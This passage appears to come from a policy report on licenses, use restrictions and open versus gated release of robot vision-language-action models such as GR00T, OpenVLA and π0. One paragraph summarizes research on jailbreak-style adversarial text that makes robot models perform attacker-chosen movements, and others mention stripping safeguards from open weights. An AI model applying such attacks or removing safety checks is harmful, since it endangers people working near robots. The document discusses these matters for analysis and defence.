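### How NVIDIA would learn of a breach

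The Open Model License doesn't require users to report changes, let NVIDIA inspect their robots or have the robots check in, whereas Intrinsic's terms require a monthly check-in. NVIDIA's model cards do link to a page for reporting safety concerns, which an employee of the integrator could use.

NVIDIA also has a partial record of who uses N1.7. According to Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, every checkpoint loads a second NVIDIA model, Cosmos-Reason2-2B, and users must accept its license on Hugging Face before they can download it. Hugging Face normally shares the contact details of people who accept a license this way with the model's owner. NVIDIA could probably use those details to warn users of a fault, but they don't show which robots run the model or whether anyone has removed a safety check.

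Other parties also redistribute the weights. For example, OpenRAL's *rskill-gr00t-n17-libero* repackages a tuned N1.7 for a different robot software framework. The Open Model License allows this as long as recipients get a copy of the license. Each time someone redistributes the weights, reports of problems become less likely to reach NVIDIA.

The license also requires products that contain an NVIDIA "Cosmos Model" to carry the words "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos" on a website or in their documentation. It defines a Cosmos Model as any multimodal model shared under the license, which seems to include N1.7. This condition is much easier to check than the one on safety guardrails, because NVIDIA can look for a missing credit with a web search but can't see from outside a factory whether a safety filter is missing.

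NVIDIA's licenses, model cards and forum replies for GR00T mention no case of the company enforcing the guardrail clause. Because a breach ends a user's rights automatically, some users may have lost theirs without either side noticing. NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to be lenient, since it gives GR00T away and sells the chips the model runs on. Cutting off a careless integrator could lose it a hardware customer.

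The clause may still be useful after an accident, though too late to help the person who was hurt. If investigators find that a firm had deleted a filter, NVIDIA can show that it had forbidden this and that the firm was running the model without a license. That helps NVIDIA's defense and might make other firms more careful.

### Who pays, and what NVIDIA can change later

The license protects NVIDIA financially whether or not anyone alters a guardrail. NVIDIA supplies the weights without a warranty, and users must cover any third-party claim against NVIDIA over their use of the model. If an integrator's packing robot breaks a worker's wrist and the worker sues NVIDIA, the integrator has to pay, to the extent that courts enforce the term. The license makes no exception for faults that were already in NVIDIA's weights.

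This term, called an indemnity, gives integrators a reason to add their own safeguards, but it is worth only as much as the integrator can pay, and a five-person firm may go bankrupt after one serious injury. NVIDIA kept the indemnity in the Open Model Agreement but left out the guardrail clause, which suggests that it is more concerned about being sued than about policing its users' safety measures.

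NVIDIA can also update the Open Model License to meet legal requirements. Users must then accept the new terms or stop using the model, including weights they downloaded earlier. For example, if a new law required robots to log every safety stop, NVIDIA could make logging a condition for N1.7. It couldn't use this power to respond to a dangerous fault unless a law required it to act. The license doesn't provide for notifying users, so an integrator would have to keep checking NVIDIA's website.

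The Open Model License also requires users to follow NVIDIA's Trustworthy AI terms, which NVIDIA publishes on a separate page. Every right the license grants is conditional on full compliance, so a user who breaches those terms could lose the right to use the model even if every guardrail is intact. The license links to the page without specifying a version, so it is unclear whether a later edit binds someone who had already downloaded the weights. A careful integrator would save a copy of the page when downloading them.

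## Licenses that forbid certain uses

Unlike NVIDIA's guardrail clause, which limits what users may do to a model, an acceptable-use license lets them run and modify the weights for any purpose that isn't on a list of banned uses. Two well-known VLAs, OpenVLA and Physical Intelligence's π0, come with such a list because their developers built them on language models that had one.

### Permission, a list and a duty to pass it on

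*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argued that AI developers should put legally enforceable limits on use into their licenses, based on their own view of how others should reuse their systems. It proposed these limits as a complement to legislation. Such licenses became known as Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL.

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) analyzed 77 clauses from seven licenses, including those for GRID, a platform for developing robot software, and Meta's Llama 2. Nearly all the clauses simply prohibit a use. Almost every license bans discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law.

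Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) has the usual structure. Meta lets users run, copy, modify and distribute the model for free if they follow a separate use policy, which is part of the agreement. Anyone who distributes the model or a modified version must include a copy of the agreement. If a user breaks a term, Meta may end the license, and the user must then delete the model.

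Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover its older open language models, require more. A developer who shares a modified Gemma must include the use restrictions as "an enforceable provision" in its own contract with the recipient. This applies even if the developer keeps the weights on its own server and only lets others query the model. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it reasonably believes that someone is breaking the terms. It doesn't explain how it would restrict a downloaded copy, and it has no obvious way to do so on a robot without a network connection.

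### Google and Meta have dropped the lists for newer models

Google released Gemma 4 in spring 2026 under Apache 2.0, which has no list of banned uses. *Gemma 4* (2026) presents the change as part of Google's long support for open technology. The old terms still apply to earlier Gemma models.

Meta made a similar change in August 2026, when it put its new open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0, according to Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026). Llama 4 still has its own license and use policy.

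Licenses with use limits were already in the minority. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found RAIL licenses on 12.1% of models and conventional open-source licenses on 61.5%. Mistral, IBM, Alibaba and Microsoft all had prominent model families whose licenses did not limit use.

The older lists of forbidden uses still matter in robotics because a VLA remains subject to the license of the language model inside it. Llama 2's terms still apply to a robot that runs on Llama 2, even though Meta switched to Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer.

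### How a language model's terms reach a robot

Researchers from Stanford, UC Berkeley, Google DeepMind and the Toyota Research Institute built OpenVLA from Llama 2 and two image-processing networks. They released the code on GitHub under the MIT License, which permits almost any use, but warned that the weights derive from Llama 2 and fall under Meta's license.

OpenVLA (2024) is labeled "mit" on Hugging Face, where users download the weights, and its model card puts every checkpoint under the MIT License. An integrator who looked only at the download page would not learn that Meta bans certain uses. The GitHub warning is the safer guide, because the OpenVLA team can't grant rights that Meta withheld.

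The documents for π0 are more consistent. Physical Intelligence built π0 on PaliGemma, a Google model that takes in images and text. A possible chain from Google to a warehouse looks like this:

1. Google publishes PaliGemma under the Gemma terms.
2. Physical Intelligence trains π0 from it and distributes the result with two licenses, Apache 2.0 and the Gemma terms.
3. Another developer converts the weights to a different file format. The repository for this conversion, *pi0-base PyTorch checkpoint*, includes both licenses, Google's required notice and a description of what changed.
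4. An integrator downloads the converted weights and fine-tunes them on a hundred recordings of box packing. In Google's terms, the tuned checkpoint is a "Model Derivative."
5. The integrator sells a robot containing the checkpoint to a warehouse.

At the last step, the integrator has to put Google's use restrictions into the sales contract, give the warehouse a copy of the Gemma terms, mark the files it changed and include the required notice. If the warehouse later sells the robot with the checkpoint still on it, it takes on the same duties, which a dealer in used machinery is unlikely to know about.

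The duty is easier to spot for the successor model. The license field in Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)* reads "gemma," so an integrator at least knows which terms to look up.

Terms inherited from a base model can also determine who may adapt a robot model. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* denies firms based in the European Union a license to the multimodal models. If someone built a VLA on Llama 4, a German integrator probably couldn't fine-tune it. An American integrator could still sell the finished robot in Germany, because Meta exempts end users of products that contain the models.

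### Which bans matter for a machine that moves

The bans come from two lists written for language models, Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* and the February 2024 version of Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*.

| Use | Llama 2 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and warfare | Banned | Not named |
| Running critical infrastructure, transport or heavy machinery | Banned | Not named |
| Violent crime | Banned | Banned, under a general ban on crime |
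| Monitoring people | Banned if it collects sensitive data without the necessary consent | Banned without consent |
| Fraud, spam and disinformation | Banned | Banned |
| Posing as a real person | Banned without permission | Banned if meant to deceive |

The first four rows matter for robots. The last two concern text and images, which a VLA doesn't produce.

Google's list omits some of the worst things a robot could do. If a firm mounted a gun on a robot running π0, no clause on weapons would apply. Google could invoke its general ban on "dangerous, illegal, or malicious activities," but a security company with a permit for the gun would deny that its use was any of the three.

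Meta's list of forbidden uses, by contrast, may ban ordinary factory work. Its ban on operating heavy machinery makes sense for a chatbot, which shouldn't be used to run a crane, but OpenVLA is designed to operate machines. A tabletop arm that weighs a few kilograms is presumably not heavy machinery, but an industrial arm that lifts car doors might be.

Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains what the company means by critical infrastructure. An electric company may not use Llama to manage a city's grid, but operators of such infrastructure may use it for unrelated work. The FAQ doesn't explain "heavy machinery." Meta considers requests for exceptions case by case, so an integrator planning to put OpenVLA on a large robot arm should ask first or choose another model.

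Neither list covers a robot that does a permitted job badly. If a packing robot breaks a worker's wrist because nobody tested it near people, the integrator may have broken safety law, but packing boxes isn't a banned purpose.

### Whether any clause protects a safety measure

Llama 2's policy has no clause against removing safety measures, but it does require users to tell end users about "any known dangers" of their system. If an integrator discovered that its tuned OpenVLA model doesn't slow down near people, it would have to warn the buyer. The duty is useful for robots, but it covers only known dangers, so an integrator can avoid it by not testing.

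Meta added a ban on intentionally removing or getting around "usage restrictions or other safety measures" to the Llama 4 policy. Google bans attempts to override or circumvent safety filters in Gemma. Both resemble NVIDIA's guardrail clause but, unlike it, seem to require intent. A firm that accidentally removed a model's safety behavior by fine-tuning it would probably not breach either ban. Neither company requires users to add a safety measure that the model lacks, such as a speed limit or an emergency stop.

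Developers of language models often back up their list of banned uses by training the model to refuse them. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models, 2024) reports that the harms Meta targeted in Llama 2's safety training correspond closely to those in its use policy. A firm that builds a robot with OpenVLA inherits Meta's ban on weapons, but OpenVLA, like other VLAs, can't refuse a request that violates it.

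### The robot makers' pledge and their terms of sale

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. According to Fortune (2022), they promised not to weaponize their advanced mobile robots or the software they develop for them, and not to help others do so. The Robot Report connected the letter to viral videos of people strapping guns to legged robots, some of them made by the signatories.

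The pledge covers only robots that move around, so it doesn't apply to a fixed arm running π0. It also doesn't bind customers unless a contract requires them to follow it.

Boston Dynamics had such a contract two years before the pledge. When it began selling Spot, its four-legged robot, online in 2020, buyers had to agree not to arm it, as CBS News reported. Under the December 2025 version of the company's *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020), the software license ends automatically and the warranty is void if a customer arms the robot or intentionally uses it to harm or intimidate a person or an animal. The company may then disable some or all of the robot's functions and claim indirect losses, which the contract otherwise rules out.

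Customers who rent the robot give up more than those who buy it. Under Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023), also updated in December 2025, the company still owns the robot. It can inspect the robot during business hours with ten days' notice and repossess it after a serious breach. It can also act before a breach, such as mounting a gun on the robot, if it has credible information that a customer intends to break the terms.

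Boston Dynamics's terms are much easier to enforce than Meta's or Google's. The company can switch off a robot that it can still reach over a network, and it can collect a leased one. Meta can tell a user to delete Llama but has to trust the user to do it.

The sale terms also come closer to protecting safety measures. They prohibit altering the robot, modifying it without permission or operating it outside the limits in the user guide. However, the consequences are milder than for weaponizing the robot. Removing a safety part voids the warranty, but it isn't among the listed grounds for ending the license and disabling the robot. Researchers who buy a license to program Spot's joints directly must acknowledge that doing so may make the robot behave unexpectedly, but the terms don't require them to test the result.

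A company can also make exceptions to its own ban. Meta's policy prohibits military use, yet TechRadar reported that Meta had offered Llama to US government agencies and their contractors for national security work. One partner was the weapons maker Lockheed Martin. A robot maker could make a similar exception for a customer it trusts, since the public has no right to enforce the terms.

### Whether a court would enforce a model's terms

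The legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubt that providers could enforce many of these limits in court. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), they note that AI companies had not yet tried.

Software owners usually enforce their licenses through copyright. A person who copies a program without following its license infringes the owner's copyright, even if they never signed anything. But US copyright protects works by human authors, and an automated training process sets a model's weights. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, the provider has to rely mainly on contract law.

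Contract claims may fail as well. In the United States they arise under state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts," state claims that would create something equivalent to a copyright. Henderson and Lemley expect preemption to apply to machine-written text, even though nobody can own a copyright in it. Courts already apply preemption to facts in a written work, which cannot be copyrighted either.

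The preemption argument seems weaker for robots, because preemption is mainly a risk for terms that restrict copying or reusing material. A promise not to arm a robot restricts what someone does with a machine, which copyright has never covered, so a court could treat it as an ordinary contract. Boston Dynamics has an even stronger position because it sells or leases a physical product and doesn't need a copyright in any weights.

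A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If an engineer gets a π0 checkpoint from a friend and never sees Google's terms, Google may struggle to show that the engineer accepted them. Google tries to solve this by treating use of the model as acceptance and by requiring each distributor to write the restrictions into its own contract. If the warehouse in the earlier example used its packing robot for a use that Google prohibits, the integrator would have a clear claim against it, but would have to sue its own customer to enforce Google's rule.

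The provider also has to find out about the breach. Meta says in its FAQ that it can't see what goes into or comes out of a model someone else has downloaded, so it depends on people reporting violations to an email address it provides. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* calls for better ways to check whether users follow these clauses.

### How often developers drop the terms

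In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) measured what happens to license terms as models spread. They collected data on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models. They then searched GitHub for Python code that ran any of 9,112 popular models and found 136,375 repositories using 6,999 of them.

Of 362,424 links between a model and a repository, 128,568 (35.5%) had conflicting licenses. One project can account for several links because it can use several models. Only 0.4% of the repositories using models with machine-learning licenses, the category that includes limits on use, kept the license terms. In 84.9% of the conflicts, a repository with a permissive license used a model with a machine-learning license.

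The result depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Commission's compatibility rules, which don't cover limits on the use of AI, to the same stage, the rate was 3.2%. Under their own rules, an application should include the model's terms even if its code has another license. But many repositories contain only code that downloads a model from Hugging Face. They don't redistribute the weights, so it is doubtful that Meta's requirement to pass on the agreement applies to them.

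Jewitt and colleagues scanned license and notice files, so their method could easily miss a warning placed elsewhere. OpenVLA's GitHub repository, for example, has its code under the MIT License and its warning about Llama 2 in the introductory text. The true rate of breaches is therefore probably lower than 35.5%, though it is still hard to explain by method alone why machine-learning terms nearly disappear.

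*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) is closer to an integrator's situation because it compares models with those derived from them. Licenses tended to change from restrictive terms, such as Gemma's and Llama's, to more open ones. The paper suggests that pressure toward openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. The MIT label on OpenVLA's weights fits this pattern.

Neither paper measures whether anyone put a model to a banned use. A developer can forget to include Meta's license and still do nothing that Meta prohibits, but the next user can't follow a list of banned uses they have never seen. Many of these mistakes would be easy to fix. Jewitt and colleagues estimate that choosing a different license would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts between models and repositories. An integrator selling a π0 robot would mainly need to add a few files and a clause in the sales contract.

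### What use limits achieve, and why they aren't open source

The best argument for these licenses is that they can work without a lawsuit. An engineer can show the list of banned uses to a manager who wants to arm a robot, and the provider can cite it to end a customer's license before anyone gets hurt. Large companies are likely to take the list seriously because their lawyers read the terms and their customers may ask about them. Meta's FAQ covers whether a registered operator of critical infrastructure under German law may use Llama, which suggests that such firms check the terms.

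Small firms and people with bad intentions, the users a provider would worry about most, have less reason to care about license terms. For example, a firm willing to mount a gun on a robot dog is unlikely to stop because it might lose its Llama license.

Supporters of open source object to the limits themselves. Under the Open Source Definition, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, a license may not exclude any field of use or discriminate against any group of people. A license that bans use in weapons or heavy machinery therefore does not qualify as open source, however sensible the ban may be. Llama 4's license would also fail to qualify because it excludes European firms. Meta calls Llama's license a "bespoke commercial license."

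The rule exists for a practical reason. Engineers build robots from many pieces of software, and if each piece had its own list of forbidden uses, they would have to check every new job against every list. A robot that uses OpenVLA for movement and an older Gemma model for planning would already be subject to two lists that treat heavy machinery differently.

Apache 2.0 doesn't forbid particular uses, but a model released under it may not be fully open. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) reports that Amanda Brock, who heads the industry group OpenUK, praised Muse Glimmer's license as truly open source but pointed out that Meta had released only the weights, not the training data or code.

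For robots, the objection to use restrictions is convincing against the lists that Meta and Google wrote for language models. Meta's list bans too much factory work, and Google's doesn't mention weapons. The objection is less convincing against a short ban on arming robots, which would affect few integrators. A developer who builds a VLA on Gemma 4 won't inherit such a ban. To impose one, the developer would have to add it to its own license and stop calling the model open source.

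## Open release of robot models and what gating gives up

In February 2025, Physical Intelligence put the weights of its robot model π0 online for anyone to download. In October 2026 it began offering its latest models through a hosted service with a waitlist, where customers fine-tune and run them on the company's servers.

### What Physical Intelligence published and what it kept

Physical Intelligence's public repository, *openpi*, holds three types of model: π0, π0-FAST and π0.5. π0-FAST generates movements piece by piece, much as a language model generates words. It follows instructions somewhat better than π0 but takes four to five times as much computation to run. π0.5 is an upgraded π0 that works better in unfamiliar surroundings. For each type, the company provides a base checkpoint trained on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, with examples for running and fine-tuning it.

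Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists openpi's license as Apache 2.0, but the weights are also subject to Google's use restrictions for Gemma.

Physical Intelligence released π0.5 without the parts that predict subtasks, turn movements into tokens or use reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), according to Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)*, the page for a version adapted to the LeRobot toolkit. The company also trained π0 on data from seven of its own robot types, but it doesn't list those recordings among the repository's contents. Outsiders can therefore test how the model reacts to a hand near the gripper but can't check whether the demonstrations ever showed one.

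*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presented a newer model of the same name in April 2026, but openpi doesn't list it. Six months later, the company still named only π0 and π0.5 when it linked to openpi, so it apparently hasn't released π0.7's weights.

Physical Intelligence announced its hosted service, the Pi API, in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026). Customers upload demonstrations, start a training job on computers the company manages, and run the tuned model through an online gateway. The company therefore receives their demonstrations and camera images, which it does not receive when someone trains π0 on their own computers.

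In 2025 the company hoped that releasing π0 would lead to new uses and larger public datasets, and it asked users for feedback. In 2026 it argued that developers struggle with the computing and data work of fine-tuning, and that it could give API customers new models quickly. It didn't present either decision as a safety measure.

### OpenVLA, SmolVLA and Chinese open models

OpenVLA, released in 2024, has seven billion parameters and was trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. Its developers warn that it needs further training to work with a robot body or setup missing from that data, so they recommend that users record their own demonstrations and fine-tune the model on them.

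Hugging Face's SmolVLA has 450 million parameters. Its license is Apache 2.0, according to the *smolvla_base* listing from Mixpeek, a company that hosts models.

Researchers at Chinese institutions have published weights too. UniVLA plans movements in a form that doesn't depend on a particular robot body. Hugging Face's *XVLA* offers a base model with 0.9 billion parameters and versions tuned for folding and for several robots. Hugging Face's *LeRobot* page also lists versions of Being-H0.5 and of Hy-VLA, which appears to be Tencent's.

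China's large technology companies are developing many more robot models. *ActionCodec2* (2026) cites Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which was trained on over 100,000 hours of real-world robot movements. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) cites Qwen-VLA, RynnBrain 1.1 and MiMo-Embodied. But a company can publish a technical report without releasing the weights, so an integrator has to check each model's download page and license before planning to use it.

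### Recall, repair and monitoring after release

A provider can't take a model back once it has published it. The day after Physical Intelligence launched openpi, GitHub listed 57 forks, which are copies of a project under other people's accounts. Those forks contain the code, but other users have also copied the weights. The company publishes π0.5's weights only for JAX, a machine-learning library. *pi0.5 base* is a third party's copy, converted for the more common PyTorch library. If Physical Intelligence deleted its files, this copy would stay online.

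Fixes don't reach users automatically either. Suppose Physical Intelligence discovered that π0.5 jerks the arm whenever a camera image freezes. It could publish a corrected checkpoint and a warning, but Hugging Face lists 328 models fine-tuned from the LeRobot version of π0.5, and each owner would have to see the warning, repeat the training and test the robot again. API customers would also need retrained models, but Physical Intelligence knows who they are, has their demonstrations and could switch off the faulty versions in the meantime.

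People who copy a model may also change the files that come with it. The third-party copy of π0.5 includes two extra files of normalization statistics, which convert between the model's numbers and real positions and movements. According to OpenVLA's page, such statistics must match the robot and the dataset. With the wrong file, a robot could reach too far or move too fast even if the weights were unchanged. The copy's owner labels the files clearly, but someone who makes a further copy might not.

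The provider also cannot monitor how people use an openly released model. Physical Intelligence invited openpi users to write by email or on GitHub, so it hears about a near miss only if someone reports it.

### How many people use open robot models

Hugging Face shows a model's downloads over the past month and the number of published models derived from it. The table combines figures from Hugging Face's *π₀ (Pi0) (LeRobot)* and *smolvla_base* pages and the pages of the other models. The count of OpenVLA's fine-tunes comes from episod's *tt-openvla*, a version of OpenVLA for specialized AI chips.

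| Model | Downloads in a month | Published fine-tunes | Date of download figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 762,383 | 29 | November 2025 |
| π0 (LeRobot version) | 26,860 | 49 | August 2026 |
| SmolVLA | 25,344 | 631 | September 2025 |
| π0.5 (LeRobot version) | 21,342 | 328 | August 2026 |
| X-VLA base model | About 1,970 | – | December 2025 |
| UniVLA | 417 | – | Undated |

These figures are from different months, so they can't be used to rank the models. OpenVLA had 30 times as many downloads as SmolVLA but less than a twentieth as many published fine-tunes. LeRobot's standard training command includes a name for publishing the result, which probably explains part of the difference. OpenVLA users may also keep their tuned models private.

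Download counts don't show how many robots use a model. Hugging Face (2026) points out that automated systems inflate the counts for small models. For example, a test server that fetches a model every night adds 30 downloads a month, even if no robot ever runs it. The counts also miss people who get Physical Intelligence's official checkpoints from the company, which stores them on Google's cloud and not on Hugging Face.

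Citations are also a poor measure of use, because a paper can cite a model without using it. *PhysBrain 1.5* cites both GR00T N1, which anyone can download, and π0.7, which apparently nobody outside Physical Intelligence can download.

Hugging Face counted 1,145 robotics datasets in 2024 and 26,991 in 2025, more than in any other category. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2025, more than 2,200 people had shared over 16,000 datasets in LeRobot's format. More than half of the datasets came from the SO-100 and SO-101, arms that cost about €225 each. The contributors seem to be researchers and hobbyists more than factories.

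Some companies use open models commercially, or plan to. NVIDIA says Franka Robotics, Humanoid and NEURA Robotics use GR00T to develop and test new robot behaviors before production. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) names Noble Machines, Standard Bots and Ultra as launch partners for the company's open robot model.

Hosted models have a longer public record. Physical Intelligence names 18 companies that have worked with it or tried the Pi API. One of them, Actor, has used Physical Intelligence's models to run a wheel loader that fills dump trucks on a commercial site with nobody in the cab. Another, Almond, had a robot smoothing the edges of machined parts after four days of work with the API. DeepMind has named partners such as Apptronik and Boston Dynamics for its gated models.

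These lists can miss commercial users of open models, so they don't establish that gated models have more. A company that publishes weights knows only the users who get in touch, whereas a company that runs a hosted service has a customer list. Physical Intelligence, for example, may not know about a small firm that has been packing boxes with π0 for a year.

### Hardware also decides which model a firm uses

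The choice of model depends on hardware as well as access terms. Cadene and colleagues measured the memory and time that several models need to predict a short sequence of movements. On a high-end desktop graphics card, π0 used 13.3 gigabytes of memory and took 0.21 seconds, while SmolVLA used 1.75 gigabytes and took 0.10 seconds. On a 2021 MacBook, π0 did not finish within the five-second limit, while SmolVLA took about 0.7 seconds on the laptop's graphics processor. A firm with only a laptop would choose SmolVLA even if π0 had better license terms and packed boxes more reliably.

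ACT, the model that LeRobot users upload most often, is smaller still, at 52 million parameters. It isn't a robot foundation model. It learns a single task from as few as 50 demonstrations, and users have to retrain it when conditions change. Cadene and colleagues credit its popularity to its speed and to how easily it learns from little data. If a provider turns away a firm with one simple job, the firm may therefore train a small model from scratch instead, without any safety advice from a provider.

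### The safety case for open weights

Supporters of open release argue that outsiders can examine a model and find faults that its developer missed or did not disclose. Runway wants hardware developers to "run, inspect and adapt" its model on their own terms. Hugging Face argues that transparency about a model's design, training and evaluation helps regulators and the public hold developers to account.

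Outsiders have already produced safety-relevant evidence in this way. Cadene and colleagues, for example, did not need Physical Intelligence's permission to run timing tests on π0. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels about 10 centimetres in the 0.21 seconds π0 needs on a desktop graphics card, and about 28 centimetres in the 0.57 seconds it needed on an A100, a data-center processor. An integrator can use these figures to work out how far people should stay from the robot.

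In *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*, Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025) adapted jailbreaking methods from language models and found text that could make commonly used VLAs perform any movement an attacker wanted. The text doesn't have to mention anything harmful, so a filter that looks for dangerous words could miss it. This kind of search uses the model's weights to calculate how each change in the text affects the output.

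Supporters also stress that an integrator with the weights can add its own checks, such as monitoring the model's internal signals and stopping the robot when a pattern that precedes a bad movement appears. The integrator can also keep the exact version that passed its site tests, whereas a faulty update to a hosted model could reach every customer's robots on the same day.

A robot with its own copy of the weights doesn't depend on a remote service. Physical Intelligence reports that some early Pi API users had trouble with network connections. A hosted service can also close, and an integrator would then have to find a new model for a working production line. OpenAI, for example, is closing its fine-tuning service for language models.

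### The safety case against open weights

One argument against open release is that the developer can't fix robots already in use when someone finds a fault. If an outside researcher publishes a paper showing that Physical Intelligence's π0 swings the arm when it sees a reflective vest, people who want to hurt someone can read it too. Keeping the weights on the provider's server would also make the attack text that Jones and colleagues searched for harder to find, because the attacker couldn't calculate how to improve the text.

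Many of the benefits also don't require publishing the weights. Speed limits, laser scanners and emergency stops all work outside the VLA, so an integrator can also use them with a hosted model. A provider can give selected researchers the weights under a contract, or let a customer run a model offline without publishing it, as DeepMind does with its testers. The risk of network failures is therefore a good argument for allowing local copies, but not for publishing the weights.

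Open release also reaches the firms that most need supervision. A person can download π0.5, record an afternoon of demonstrations and put the robot next to coworkers without reading a safety recommendation. This takes even less effort with newer models; 易 reports that light fine-tuning of GR00T 2 takes about 30 minutes on one consumer graphics card. A provider that reviews applications can at least ask who will be near the robot.

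The usual concern about releasing a language model's weights is that users will remove its safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful Chinese open-weight model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A VLA usually has no trained refusals to remove, so publishing its weights sacrifices less protection of this kind. The greater loss for robots is that the provider can't find and warn people using a faulty model.

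Open release makes faults easier to find but harder to fix than gating does. Which matters more depends on who uses the model. A flaw that shows up only in rare situations might stay hidden for years if a single company tests the model, so wide inspection would be valuable. The more common danger is probably a hurried integrator who never tested the robot near people. Publishing the weights does nothing about that danger. A good access process could reduce it, but only among firms that go through the process.

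### An invented example of firms that go elsewhere

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider publishes its weights and 100 integrators use them to deploy robots, 10 of whom deploy an unsafe one. If the provider gates the model instead, it admits 40 integrators and checks their work, so only 4% of them deploy an unsafe robot. Of the other 60, 50 use a rival open model and 10 give up.

If a share *r* of the firms using the rival are unsafe, the expected number of unsafe deployments is

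40 × 0.04 + 50 × *r* = 1.6 + 50*r*.

The gate breaks even with open release when this equals 10, which happens at *r* = 16.8%.

| Situation | Unsafe among admitted firms | Unsafe among firms using the rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | – | – | 10 |
| Gate, 12% of rival's users unsafe | 1.6 | 6 | 7.6 |
| Gate, 25% of rival's users unsafe | 1.6 | 12.5 | 14.1 |

Improving the gate has little effect on the result. Even if every admitted firm were perfectly safe, the break-even rate would rise only from 16.8% to 20%, because the provider's careful work with its 40 customers matters less than what happens at the 50 firms it never sees.

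The total number of unsafe deployments depends on how good the rival model is as well as how safe it is. If the rival were so poor that only 20 firms used it and 40 gave up, a 25% unsafe rate would produce 5 unsafe deployments among those 20 firms and 6.6 in total, compared with 10 under open release. Gating would lead to more unsafe deployments than open release only if the rate among the rival's users exceeded 42%. A poor rival therefore undermines gating less than a fairly good one with weak safety measures. However, 40 firms would go without robots that most of them would have run safely.

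The gate may also be less effective than it looks. Suppose it only admits firms that were already careful, without changing how anyone behaves. The 40 admitted firms would then have had 1.6 unsafe deployments under open release too, which leaves 8.4 among the other 60, or 14%. If the 50 firms that use the rival stay at 14%, they have 7 unsafe deployments and the total is 8.6. The whole improvement, from 10 to 8.6, comes from the ten firms that gave up. A 4% unsafe rate among a provider's testers therefore doesn't show that its program made anyone safer.

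The example counts every unsafe deployment equally. A wheel loader can do much more damage than a tabletop arm, so a gate that kept only the heaviest machines from careless users could be worthwhile even if the total number of unsafe deployments rose.

### How good the open rivals are now

The best open robot models have improved quickly. Runway released the weights and fine-tuning code for Praxis-1 in November 2026 under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. Praxis-1 is a world action model, like GR00T 2, and has 27 billion parameters. Runway reports that it succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 episodes on RoboLab-120, a simulated benchmark. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in 28.0%, Cosmos3 Nano in 36.8% and FLUX 3 Action in 42.9%.

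With 1,200 independent episodes per model, the 18.2-percentage-point lead over π0.5 is too large to be chance, though the 3.3-point lead over FLUX 3 Action could be. A firm that can't get into the Pi API beta can therefore download a model that scores much higher on this test than anything Physical Intelligence is known to have published.

It is less clear how Praxis-1 compares with the gated models. Runway's comparison doesn't include DeepMind's On-Device 2 or the models behind the Pi API. Physical Intelligence writes that its latest model learns from less data and is more capable, but gives no comparable score. In DeepMind's own 2025 comparison, its first on-device model beat its best on-device competitor, but that result is old.

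General-purpose models that stay on their developers' servers do better on the same benchmark. According to 易, GPT-6 Astra completed 74.8% of RoboLab-120 tasks when run in an agent framework. But it took an average of 18.56 seconds to select each action, so 20 actions would require more than six minutes of computation. A firm that packs a box a minute would still choose Praxis-1 or another fast model.

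Physical Intelligence lists Ultra, which makes a two-armed warehouse robot, as an early API user, and Runway lists it as a launch partner. So at least one firm already treats the hosted and open models as alternatives worth trying side by side. If Physical Intelligence imposed a strict safety review, Ultra would have another model ready to use.

So for at least some jobs, an open rival is good enough to attract firms that gated providers refuse. It is unknown how safe its users are. Runway's announcement doesn't report any safety tests, and a success rate on moving mugs and combs doesn't show how often an arm comes too close to someone. A provider that wants to know whether its gate helps should run its own safety tests on the leading open models too, which it can do without permission because the weights are public.

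### What American firms did with Chinese language models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It examines Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. None of these uses involved controlling robots, but the companies faced a choice much like the one an integrator faces.

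DoorDash and Airbnb chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best American ones. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It also reports that Airbnb used customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and that one of them supported an assistant that handled about 80,000 exchanges a day.

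American developers would have sold these companies access to closed models, but the companies preferred weights they could download and adapt. In the invented example, the 50 firms that use the rival might therefore include many that never applied to the gated program. A provider that counted only its rejected applicants would underestimate how many firms went elsewhere because of its terms.

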